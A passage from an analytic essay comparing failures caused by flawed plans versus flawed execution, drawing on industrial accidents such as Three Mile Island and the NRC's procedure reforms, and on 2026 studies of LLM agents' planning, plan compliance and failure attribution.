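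The assumption also relies on the system for managing changes, and such systems fail. Bridges and Clark quote the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout. It found that BP's drilling team appeared to have made changes "in ad hoc fashion without any formal risk analysis", although BP had rules for changing procedures. Bridges and Clark add that many companies don't regularly update their procedures for non-routine work, where mistakes are most dangerous.

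The law still allows a review team to question every step of a procedure, although doing so would take more time. The same federal rule requires a hazard analysis to address "the hazards of the process", and a dangerous instruction is surely one of them.

### How often the text is at fault

Few figures exist on how often procedures are wrong, and most come from people with an interest in them. Bridges and Marshall rank the accuracy and clarity of procedures as the most cited root cause of accidents, based on an analysis by Bridges's firm of more than 15,000 safety and operational incidents. If that is even roughly right, it casts doubt on the idea that others have already ensured accuracy. But the ranking combines wrong instructions with unclear ones, and an unclear instruction may be correct. Reason's figure of nearly 70% for the nuclear industry has a similar weakness, because it includes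 missing procedures.

More precise numbers exist for a related kind of document, the specification of a control system. This is the statement of what a set of instruments, switches and software must do to run a machine or a plant, so it plays roughly the part that a procedure plays for an operator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents in a booklet, HSE's *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the results:

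| Primary cause | Share of incidents | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system went into service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

By this count, inadequate specifications caused three times as many incidents as mistakes in operation and maintenance. In 22 of the 34 cases the fault existed before the system began operating, and in seven more a later change to the system introduced it.

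Many of these systems presumably met their specifications. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply whose pressure was normally high enough for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded so that staff could arrange another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure remained trapped in the line, so the alarm stayed silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but the designers wanted to know whether water was available. A HAZOP team would very likely have listed the alarm as a safeguard against losing the supply.

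The HSE figures don't transfer directly to procedures. The booklet uses its case studies to show that companies could have prevented obvious defects, so the incidents are probably not a random sample. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995. Unlike control systems, operators often notice that an instruction makes no sense and do something better, so a wrong procedure probably causes fewer accidents than a wrong specification. Accident figures will also undercount wrong procedures, because when operators quietly correct them there is no accident to investigate.

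### Errors that reviews find anyway

The main objection to this is that reviews of departures do find errors in procedures, as published cases show. In one, a company overhauled its whole safety programme after several near misses and accidents. It wrote detailed procedures for every non-routine task and called in training experts. One procedure covered a pair of feeders that supplied catalyst to a reactor. Operators frequently had to isolate one feeder, release its pressure, refill it and restart it while the other kept running.

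The review found that the written procedure lacked two steps: closing the valve on the drain line and later verifying that it was closed. The classroom training didn't mention the valve, and the training in the plant didn't always cover it. If an operator left the valve open and then opened the feed line, the contents of the reactor could rush backwards into a drum that wasn't built for them. The senior operators on the team realised that a newcomer might not recognise the sound of the backflow and react too slowly. The team recommended a corrected sequence and a checklist, and the company eventually fitted a larger relief valve on the drum.

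This is good evidence that such reviews can find errors in the text. It is also good evidence against relying on others to get the text right, because this company had just written its procedures with unusual care and still left out the valve. Another review at an ammonia plant found that the instructions for starting some high-pressure pumps needed more detail on how fast to raise the temperature. Heating too quickly could damage the steel lining of the vessels and eventually make a vessel fail.

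But it matters how a review finds such errors, and the refinery worksheet on loss of cooling water records this in detail. Step 2, the instruction to "block in" the olefin feed at the flow control valves, has at least three flaws: it comes before the pump shutdown, omits the bypass valve, and is ambiguously worded.

The phrase "block in" is ambiguous. A flow control valve opens and closes on commands from the control room, and manual block valves sit on either side of it. A field operator who closes a manual valve has blocked in the feed, but the control room operator also has to command the control valve to close, and the phrase doesn't make that clear. If she doesn't close it, it may be fully open when the plant restarts, presumably because its controller responds to the lack of flow by opening it. Too much olefin would then enter the reactor, which could cause a runaway reaction.

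| Flaw in the text | How the worksheet records it | What the team knew | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting the valves comes before stopping the pump | Step performed wrong: the operator closes the valves before shutting down the pump | In practice, operators usually stop the pump first | Move step 3 ahead of step 2 |
| The bypass valve is missing | Step not performed: the operator fails to make sure that the bypass is closed | Field operators learn in training to check bypasses every time | None |
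| "Block in" is ambiguous | Step not performed: the operator fails to close the control valve from the control room | Control room operators learn to command the valve closed first | Adopt rules for writing procedures, including common terminology |

In every row, the worksheet records the flaw in the text as the cause of something an operator does or fails to do. This follows from the way Bridges and Clark define their prompts. Under "step not performed", they say an employee might miss a step because he forgot it, because he didn't understand its importance, or because the procedure didn't include it. The method therefore treats a bad procedure only as one possible reason for a person's mistake. Even an operator who carries out steps 2 and 3 exactly as written appears in the worksheet under "step performed wrong".

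That entry makes sense only if the team was comparing the text with something else, in this case the way the refinery's operators really worked, which the team knew from experience and training. The team used the text as its list of topics and the operators' practice as its standard. A team that had only the text might still have found the problem with the pump, since most process engineers know that a pump shouldn't run against a closed valve. It would have had a harder time with the bypass, which it could have seen only on a drawing or in the plant. It would probably have missed the problem with "block in", because the phrase looks clear to anyone who doesn't know that the control room has to do something too.

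The team's trust in practice also affected its recommendations. It made none about the bypass valve because the operators' training already covered it. It also noted that an operator might close the block valves on both sides of the control valve, trapping liquid that could expand as it warms and damage the valve. Operators learn to close only one, so the team again left the wording unchanged. This may be good enough for experienced staff, but a contractor or new operator who relies on the written procedure would be no better off than before the review.

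Practice can therefore make up for a bad text, but only if the practice is good. At BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion during a start-up killed 15 people in 2005, operators routinely filled the bottom of a column above the high-level switch's connection. Bridges and Clark believe that a step-by-step review of the start-up would probably have identified the switch as critical and might have led to its being moved higher. They may be right, but a team that took the operators' routine as its standard would have had no reason to question the overfilling. The crews who cleaned pipes with natural gas also had a settled practice, and it agreed with the plan. Where nobody has carried out a plan before, there is no practice to compare it with, and the team has only the text and its members' knowledge of the work.

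## Whether the plan is the main suspect in AI agents

An agent's plan is new and untested, which may give reviewers reason to suspect it more than its execution. But agents also make many mistakes while carrying out steps. If those mistakes cause most failures, reviewers can keep asking what happens when a step is skipped or done wrong. In 2026, several groups published evidence on the causes of agent failures. The most direct test is to give an agent a good plan and see whether it still fails.

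### Good plans and failed tasks

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) ran this test on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. Experts had already marked the points that any successful attempt must pass through. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, turned these points into short written plans, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. The same model then tried to carry out the plans by clicking, typing and searching. According to a language model grader, it completed every step in 38.5% of cases and achieved the goal in 36.4%. Two other small models did worse with these plans. Claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded in 29.2% of tasks and gemini-flash-2.5 in 17.3%.

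Most of the errors the researchers counted look like poor execution. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page. When the model went straight to a web address, the address didn't exist 32% of the time. One action in six took place outside the task's website. In a tenth of the failures, the model repeated the same action more than three times.

The plans left a lot open, however, with about three steps each for a task that took the agent about seven actions. As with "isolate the pump", each step leaves some planning to whoever performs it, and an agent that invents a web address has also chosen a bad way to do the step. The agent did better with the human plans than with plans it had written in ordinary English. It did nearly as well as with the human plans when it wrote its own in PDDL, a formal language that states the conditions and effects of each step. So bad plans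 caused some of the failures, but most remained when the plans were good.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 380 runs of three agent systems on research questions and software repairs, of which 220 failed. For each failure, experts marked the component responsible and the step at which the failure became inevitable. Components that act on the outside world, by browsing websites or editing code, were responsible for about half of the failures. Components that plan the work and assign it were responsible for 18% to 29%, depending on the system.

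The rule for assigning blame favours the planners, though. If a later component was supposed to catch an error, such as a bad plan, and missed it, the experts blamed that component, because until then the system could still have recovered. In two of the three systems, the decisive errors also clustered in the first few steps, which Chen and colleagues link to the initial planning and division of work. Some errors that the experts assigned to the acting components may have begun with a poor instruction.

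### How often models write correct plans

Even if execution causes more failures, models may still write many bad plans. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning of 12 models separately from execution, using 4,209 cases from 22 subject areas. In 1,109 of the cases, the model received a task and a set of tools and had to write a complete plan, including every tool call, before doing anything. A plan counted as correct only if it was logical, could be carried out and met all the requirements. A language model marked each plan against a reference solution but could accept a different plan that worked.

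OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a correct plan in 74.5% of these cases, and the weakest of the 12 models did so in 8.4%. The markers also recorded six types of error. A plan can contain more than one type, so the error rates don't add up to the share of incorrect plans.

| Error type | What goes wrong in the plan | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | It misreads what the user wants | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
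| Incompleteness | It leaves out part of the task | 2.9% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraint violation | It breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4% | 16.7% | 24.4% | 43.7% |
| Logic | Steps are in an impossible order or lack something they depend on | 6.3% | 6.9% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Tool use | It uses a tool for something the tool doesn't do | 2.3% | 4.7% | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Hallucination | It relies on invented facts or results | 3.8% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
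| **Correct plans** | | **74.5%** | **71.3%** | **64.1%** | **19.5%** |

The best models rarely misunderstood the goal, at least when the task stated it in writing. Their most common error by far was breaking a constraint. About two thirds of GPT-5's incorrect plans (16.4 of 25.5) did so, assuming every plan that broke a constraint counted as incorrect.

Plans got worse when the models had more tools to choose from. Sun and colleagues added tools that looked relevant but weren't, and on a matched set of tasks the share of GPT-5's whole plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. When GPT-5 only had to choose its next few actions and could see the results of earlier ones, the extra tools lowered its score by 6.7 points. An office agent with access to email, calendars, file storage and a payment system is in much the same position as the models given extra tools.

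Another 400 cases had no solution, so the right response was to decline. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 19% of the tasks with missing information and 16% of those from which the researchers had removed a necessary tool. If a model writes a plan for such a task anyway, the plan will fail however carefully the model executes it.

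Sun and colleagues then checked whether better plans led to better results. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan using the six error types, and the model that wrote the plan revised it once and carried it out. In one environment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average task score rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. GPT-4o's share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, and its score from 0.56 to 0.63.

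The gain may have been so small for several reasons. Execution may have been the limit, as it was on the live websites. The agents may already have been working around errors in their first plans, as operators do with bad procedures. Or the revisions may have mainly improved the plans' marks, since the critic looked for the same six errors that were used to mark them.

### When an agent follows a poor plan

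In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the agent's plan and observed the effects. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model read and edit code to fix reported bugs. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The plan was a standard workflow in the agent's instructions: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. People wrote it for use on any bug, so it is closer to a plant procedure than to a plan that an agent writes for one job.

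To measure how well an agent followed the plan, software labelled each of its actions with a phase. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the software's almost perfectly. The compliance score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
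- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus any other kinds of activity in the run.

The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a low value on one can't be fully offset by the others. These examples apply the formulas to four invented runs:

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
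| Reproduce, find, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Find, reproduce, patch, validate, and run the project's old tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Find, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The score measures what kind of work the agent does, not how good the work is. An agent that writes a useless test still gets credit for the reproduction phase.

Liu and colleagues ran each model with the standard plan, with no plan, and with six variants. Two variants dropped a phase (reproduction or validation), two added one (running the project's old tests, or summarising the changes), one put the patch before the reproduction test, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan than with the standard one. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan.

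The clearest evidence that a flawed plan can hurt an agent's work comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Without a plan, they fixed only slightly fewer bugs, because they had learned much the same workflow in training and largely kept to it. With a plan that lacked the reproduction phase, they fixed notably fewer. They also reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, so the incomplete plan seems to have suppressed a useful habit. This suggests that reviewers can't assume a competent agent will fill in an obvious missing step.

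The conclusion is weaker for the other two models. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan had no validation phase. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly without the reproduction phase, but in 349 of those runs it wrote commands in a format that the software couldn't read. It did the same in 413 runs when the plan only added a summary at the end, which shouldn't make a bug harder to fix. Small changes to the instructions disrupted this model's ability to write usable commands, which is more basic than its approach to the bug. None of the variants included a dangerous instruction, so the study shows the effects of a gap or an odd order in a plan, but not of a harmful step.

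Following the standard plan also hurt sometimes. Each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs only when it worked without a plan, or 4 to 16 after allowing for random variation between runs. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code to pass it. This is a planning failure, because the plan didn't suit the bug. Alternatively, the models may have succeeded without a plan because they had seen the solutions in training.

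Repeating the plan every five steps improved results for all four models. As a run gets longer, the plan has to compete with more error messages and file contents, so some of the failures under the standard plan resemble Reason's lapses.

### Why planning and execution are hard to separate

An agent may write a plan and then do something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three fairly small open models to write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. Software checked whether each agent carried out all the steps in order, allowing other actions in between. Depending on the model, 22% to 27% of runs passed in a simulated household, 12% to 25% in software repair, and 42% to 68% on one of two sets of web tasks. Longer plans passed much less often. In the household, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans with four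 or five steps and 5% to 21% for those with six or seven.

Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent kept to its plan. On 100 of the household runs, two annotators agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Oota and colleagues also built versions of the agent that had to keep to a plan. One wrote a complete plan and carried it out without revision. Another revised the remaining steps after completing each step. The table compares their success rates with those of the agent that had the plan only as advice.

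| Tasks | Model | Plan as advice | Fixed plan, enforced | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| Software repair | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
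| Web tasks (WebArena) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |

If bad execution were the whole problem, enforcing the plan should have fixed most of it. Enforcement helped Gemma a great deal on household tasks and software repair. Elsewhere the gains were modest, and DeepSeek did 10 points worse on the web tasks, which suggests that departing from the plan had helped it more often than it hurt. The comparison isn't exact, because each version wrote its own plans and the agents sometimes reached their action limit before finishing. Oota and colleagues report a much larger gain on household tasks, from 48% to 92%, but that version carried out several plans for each task and kept the most promising result.

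It was also hard to tell from a plan's text whether it would work. A language model scored the household plans from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the task, and the scores had almost no relation to success (the correlation was never above 0.18). Most of the average scores were above 2.4, which leaves little variation to compare with success, and the judge was a small model. Still, the result suggests that having a model read and score plans may not catch the bad ones.

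Replanning makes it even harder to separate planning failures from execution failures. On the live websites, letting agents write one new plan after a failure raised the success rate, although gemini-flash-2.5 gained very little. Suppose an agent plans to filter a shop's products by price, finds that the site has no such filter, and sorts the list instead. Its first plan was inadequate, but the task succeeds and nobody records a failure. If the agent then clicks the wrong product, that counts as an execution failure on the second plan. Yet the new plans matched the human ones less closely than the old plans had, possibly because Aghzal and colleagues told the model to list only the remaining steps when it kept part of its old plan.

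Failure attribution means working out afterwards what caused a failure, using a full record of what each component received and did. Automatic tools for this are improving, but the answer depends on the definition of a decisive error. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, look for the earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success. Suppose a planner tells a search agent to look up hotels in the wrong city, and a checker that is meant to compare the result with the request approves it. The checker is at fault by the first definition and the planner by the second.

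Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a run that failed because the system ignored a requirement that a place be within a five-minute walk. The component that assigned the work might not have passed the requirement on properly, or the web agent might have neglected it. Loops are especially confusing, so their method assigns fault to the planner if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, and to the agent if it still fails when the planner keeps proposing sensible changes.

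The table shows how often the best tools in these studies matched the correct answers. Both Wang and colleagues and Deng and colleagues used Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that people had labelled.

| Tool and test | Right component | Exact step | Right type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failed runs, from the full record alone | 65.9% | 30.3% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, hand-built systems in Who&When | 77.6% | 29.3% | Not tested |
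| Wang and colleagues, automatically built systems in Who&When | 76.8% | 52.0% | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues, all of Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues, 300 runs from a collection with deliberately planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% | 41.0% |

The planted errors were much easier to locate, but the tool identified the type of error correctly in only 41% of runs, and an investigator needs the type to tell a planning failure from an execution failure. The tools may also miss planning errors more often than others. In one of the systems Chen and colleagues studied, a tool found the exact step for 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Assigning blame automatically could therefore understate the planner's share. Chen and colleagues' figure of 18% to 29%, by contrast, came from human experts, who agreed fairly well about which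 component was responsible.

### The balance as execution improves

In these studies, faulty execution caused more of the agents' failed tasks than flawed planning did, so reviewing only the plan would be a mistake. But the studies counted failed tasks, not harm. An agent that clicks a dead link nine times fails its task, usually without doing harm. An agent that carries out a bad plan well may delete files that the legal department needed, while a clumsy agent with the same plan might never get as far as the deletion. Faulty execution can also do harm, for example if the agent deletes the wrong folder. None of these studies measured how much of the harm comes from flawed plans and how much from faulty execution.

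Most of the models were also small or dated from 2025, and none of the agents ran on the strongest models of late 2026. If execution has improved since then and planning hasn't, flawed plans now cause a larger share of the failures. Suppose an agent writes adequate plans for 75 out of 100 tasks, carries out 40% of those plans successfully, and never succeeds with a bad plan. It fails 70 tasks, 25 of them because of the plan. If it learns to carry out 95% of its adequate plans, it fails about 29 tasks, and 25 of those failures are still due to the plan.

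But planning has also been improving, perhaps faster. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the share of correct whole plans rose from 19.5% with GPT-4o (2024) to 74.5% with GPT-5 (2025), while the share of correct choices about the next few actions rose only from 57.6% to 77.4%. No study here followed planning and execution in the same agents across several generations of models, so any trend in the share of failures caused by bad plans is a guess. That share is probably growing in routine work, where capable agents now seldom misclick, and growing less in long jobs, where agents keep planning as they go.

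The mix of planning errors has changed too. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the rates of incomplete plans, faulty logic, misused tools and misread goals each fell by more than 80%, while broken constraints and invented facts fell by only about 60%. An agent with an incomplete or illogical plan often gets stuck, and somebody notices, but an agent whose plan ignores a spending limit can carry out every step without an error message.

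## Plans that rest on false beliefs

An AI agent's plan can respect every limit, put its steps in a sensible order and still fail because the agent believed something false about the world. This is a false-premise plan, one that would work if the world were as its author believed. People make such plans too. For example, a man plans to take the 8:15 bus to the station and catch the 8:50 train, but the bus company changed its timetable last week and the bus now leaves at 8:05.

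An illogical plan, by contrast, fails even if everything its author believes is true. If the man's own timetable shows the bus reaching the station at 8:55, he can't catch the 8:50 train. A friend could find this mistake just by comparing the plan with the timetable. To discover that the timetable is out of date, the friend would have to check something else, such as the notice at the bus stop.

Everyone who writes a plan relies on beliefs about the starting state and about what each action does. An illogical plan would fail even if those beliefs were true, while a false-premise plan would work if they were true but fails because at least one is false. The man with the old timetable was wrong about the starting state. The crew at Chernobyl were wrong about an action, since they believed that the emergency shutdown button could only slow the reactor.

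### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry away the reactor's heat, so pressure in its cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, both as designed. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the fuel was still giving off heat.

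The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tall tank that opens into the cooling circuit. Normally the tank holds water with steam above it, and the steam acts as a cushion that lets operators control the pressure. The rest of the circuit is normally full of water, so the level in the pressurizer shows whether the whole circuit has enough. The plant had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor itself.

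When a leak is at the top of the pressurizer, the water level there no longer shows how much water is in the reactor. The pressure fell until water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. The level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up. They had learned in training never to let it fill completely, because water barely compresses, so without the steam cushion a small temperature change can cause a damaging jump in pressure. The plant's written instructions also prohibited it, except during certain tests. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant listed a falling pressurizer level as a sign of a leak. So the operators stopped one emergency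 pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. The top of the core later boiled dry, and about half of the core melted.

The operators also believed that the relief valve had closed, because a light on the control panel had gone out. But the light showed only whether the valve's controls were receiving power to open it, and nothing on the panel showed the valve's position.

The belief about the water level came from the procedures and training. The plant's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had also had a warning in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another of its plants, and the operators there cut back the emergency water for the same reason. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before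 the accident.

The operators had some evidence against their beliefs. The pressure stayed low while the level rose, and the pressure and temperature readings together showed that the water was boiling. An emergency procedure also listed a temperature above 200 °F (93 °C) in the valve's discharge pipe as a sign that the valve was open. The reading was higher than that, but the operators discounted it because a small leak had kept it high for some time before the accident. Separately, someone had left two valves closed in the backup water supply to the steam generators, a plain execution failure that probably made little difference to the damage.

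The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious one. It traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. In Reason's terms, the operators made a mistake, not a slip. The people who wrote the instructions and designed the training bear most of the fault for the false belief about the level. The operators share the fault for the false belief about the valve with the people who designed the light and the managers who had tolerated the leak.

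A procedural HAZOP would probably not have exposed the false belief about the pressurizer level. A team applying the guide word "less" to the emergency water would have worried about an operator cutting the flow too early, and would very likely have listed the level as a safeguard.

### How the nuclear industry came to suspect its procedures

After the accident, investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined the procedures. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, by Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, lists the investigators' findings. The procedures seldom described how the plant should respond to an action, so operators couldn't tell from the text that something had gone wrong. It wasn't always clear which procedure applied to which situation, and the text gave little help with working out what was happening. Some names in the text didn't match the labels on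 the control panel. Operators had no formal way to suggest corrections.

The procedures were also event-based, meaning each one dealt with a particular accident. Operators first had to decide which accident they were facing and then choose the matching procedure. If they misidentified the accident, every later step would rest on a false premise, however carefully they followed the text.

The industry replaced these with symptom-based procedures, which Ostrom and colleagues also call function-oriented. Operators monitor a few critical safety functions, those most important for keeping radioactive material inside the plant, and restore any that are failing. According to NRC's *Task HF4*, the aim was to let operators control a disturbance without first diagnosing its cause.

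NRC's *Task II.K* counts nine bulletins that the agency issued to plants between April and July 1979. One, issued within weeks of the accident, told operators at plants like Three Mile Island not to rely on the pressurizer level alone. Once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, operators were generally to keep them running for at least 20 minutes and until the cooling water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. This rule works wherever the leak is, because it guards against the danger itself, the water boiling away.

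A symptom-based procedure does not depend on a correct diagnosis, but it still depends on the plan's other premises. Someone must still know which reading shows whether the core has enough water. The pressurizer level is also a symptom, and a procedure based on it would have repeated the error.

The NRC therefore also reformed how companies wrote procedures. Its action plan after the accident, set out in NUREG-0660 and NUREG-0737, required companies to carry out new analyses of disturbances and accidents and to upgrade their emergency procedures, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The new procedures had to cover less severe but more likely emergencies, which companies had not addressed before, according to *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*. The NRC's *Task I.C* describes plans for the agency to run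 its own analyses of selected disturbances to check the methods that reactor manufacturers used to generate procedures.

In 1982 the agency published NUREG-0899, its guidelines for writing the procedures, and required each plant to submit a "procedures generation package". The package described how the plant would adapt the technical guidelines for its type of reactor to its own equipment and make the text usable. Plants also had to verify and validate the finished procedures.

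Verification and validation are different tests. Ostrom and colleagues, who helped to rewrite the emergency procedures for a government test reactor in Idaho, define them this way:

- Verification checks that a procedure is technically correct according to the plant's design documents and that it follows the rules for writing procedures.
- Validation checks that people can use the procedure. A crew talks it through at a table, walks through it next to the equipment, or tries it on a simulator.

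Verification checks a plan against documents, so a plan based on a false belief in those documents can still pass. For example, the clinic's plan for its vaccine fridge tells nurses to wait half an hour before putting the vaccines back. The plan passes verification if the manufacturer's manual says that the fridge cools down in half an hour. Validation can reveal the mistake if the test includes the real equipment. A nurse who tries the plan with an empty fridge and a thermometer will find that this fridge takes three hours, but one who only talks it through at a table probably won't.

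The Idaho team built a similar test into the procedures themselves, so that the user in effect tests the author's beliefs every time. The left column of each page gives the instruction, sometimes with a sign that it has worked, and the right column gives the step to take if it hasn't. The team illustrated the layout with a procedure for changing a light bulb. Before removing the bulb, the user confirms that the lamp is unplugged, and if it isn't, unplugs it. At the end, the user turns on the lamp, and if it doesn't light, checks whether the switch has power.

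### What inspectors found later

Requiring companies to verify and validate their procedures didn't ensure that they did it well. The NRC began auditing the upgraded procedures in 1984, and its *Information Notice No. 86-64, Supplement 1* (1987) reports deficiencies in all the major aspects of the companies' upgrade programmes. The agency had mostly checked whether companies were following the process they had promised, but in early 1988, nearly nine years after the accident, it suspended those checks and concentrated on whether the procedures were technically adequate and usable.

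At the Connecticut Yankee plant, for example, NRC inspectors checked whether the procedures were technically correct, whether operators could physically carry them out with the existing equipment, and whether the text was usable. NUREG-1358, published in 1989, describes the lessons from the NRC's 1988 inspections, which covered 29 plants according to Ostrom and colleagues and 28 according to the NRC's own summary. Some plants had written their guide for procedure writers only after writing the procedures. Some had verified and validated the procedures incorrectly or not at all.

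A further round of inspections, from October 1988 to September 1991, found that some companies had fixed these problems but that many had not. NRC (1992) lists the errors that resulted, and several are false premises:

| What inspectors found in the procedures | What the author must have believed |
|---|---|
| The plant lacked suitable instruments for the actions specified | Operators can read the value that the step depends on |
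| The accident itself would make an action impossible, through conditions at the scene or failed equipment | People can reach the place, and the equipment still works |
| Necessary equipment was inaccessible, or nobody had put it ready | The tools are where the step needs them |
| Steps were incorrect, unnecessary or incomplete | Various |

An author who pictures the plant on an ordinary day can easily make the error in the second row. For example, a step that sends someone to open a valve by hand works in normal conditions but not after the accident has filled the room with steam.

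The findings don't show how often a step was wrong, because the notice gives no counts. They also varied between plants. At Crystal River in Florida, NRC inspectors found numerous technical deficiencies in 1988 but judged the procedures adequate for the plant to keep running. NRC reported that a team at another site in late 1989 found the procedures technically correct, with only minor problems in verification and validation. The reforms also rested on limited evidence. Ostrom and colleagues found that most advice on writing procedures was "good practice" that nobody had tested by experiment.

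### Letting a program check the plan

Software can partly verify an AI agent's plan. The usual approach describes the world as a set of facts, and each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it starts) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). Planning researchers often write these descriptions in PDDL, the language Aghzal and colleagues had their web agents use.

The checker begins with the set of facts that hold at the start, *s*. For each action *a* in turn, it tests whether all of the action's preconditions are in *s*. If one is missing, it rejects the plan. Otherwise it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true:

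*s′* = (*s* \ *del*(*a*)) ∪ *add*(*a*)

After the last action, it tests whether the final set contains every fact in the goal.

Suppose the office agent from earlier wants to free up space on the shared drive. At the start, the only fact is "originals exist". The goal is to make "copies exist", "space is free" and "manager informed" all true. The agent can take five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
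|---|---|---|---|
| Connect to the archive | None | Archive connected | |
| Copy the old files to the archive | Archive connected, originals exist | Copies exist | |
| Compare the copies with the originals | Originals exist, copies exist | Copies match | |
| Delete the originals | Copies match | Space is free | Originals exist |
| Report to the manager | Space is free | Manager informed | |

The agent's first plan is to connect, copy, delete, compare and report. The checker accepts the first two actions, then stops at "delete" because "copies match" isn't yet true. Even if the table's writer had forgotten that precondition, the checker would have stopped one step later, at the comparison, which needs the originals that would already have been deleted. The agent moves the comparison ahead of the deletion, and the plan passes.

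Suppose instead that the "Archive" folder is a shortcut back to the old files on the shared drive. The agent connects to it without difficulty. Its copying program skips any file that is already at the destination, so it copies nothing. The comparison succeeds because the agent is comparing each file with itself. The agent then deletes the originals, which were the only copies, and tells the manager how much space she has gained.

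The checker still approves this plan because the table hasn't changed, but the table now has one error. In this office, deleting the originals also makes "copies exist" false. Adding the precondition "the archive is a separate place" would help only if someone checked where the archive was before marking it true. If the agent marked it true because of the folder's name, the plan would pass again.

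So the checker shows that the plan will work if the table is right. It can catch plans that would fail even with a correct table, such as those with steps in an impossible order, which even GPT-5 sometimes wrote in tests by Sun and colleagues. It can't find false beliefs in the table itself.

### Errors in the translation

Someone also has to write the table. In many systems, a language model translates a manager's plain-language request into formal statements. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for LLM agents, and identified this translation as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

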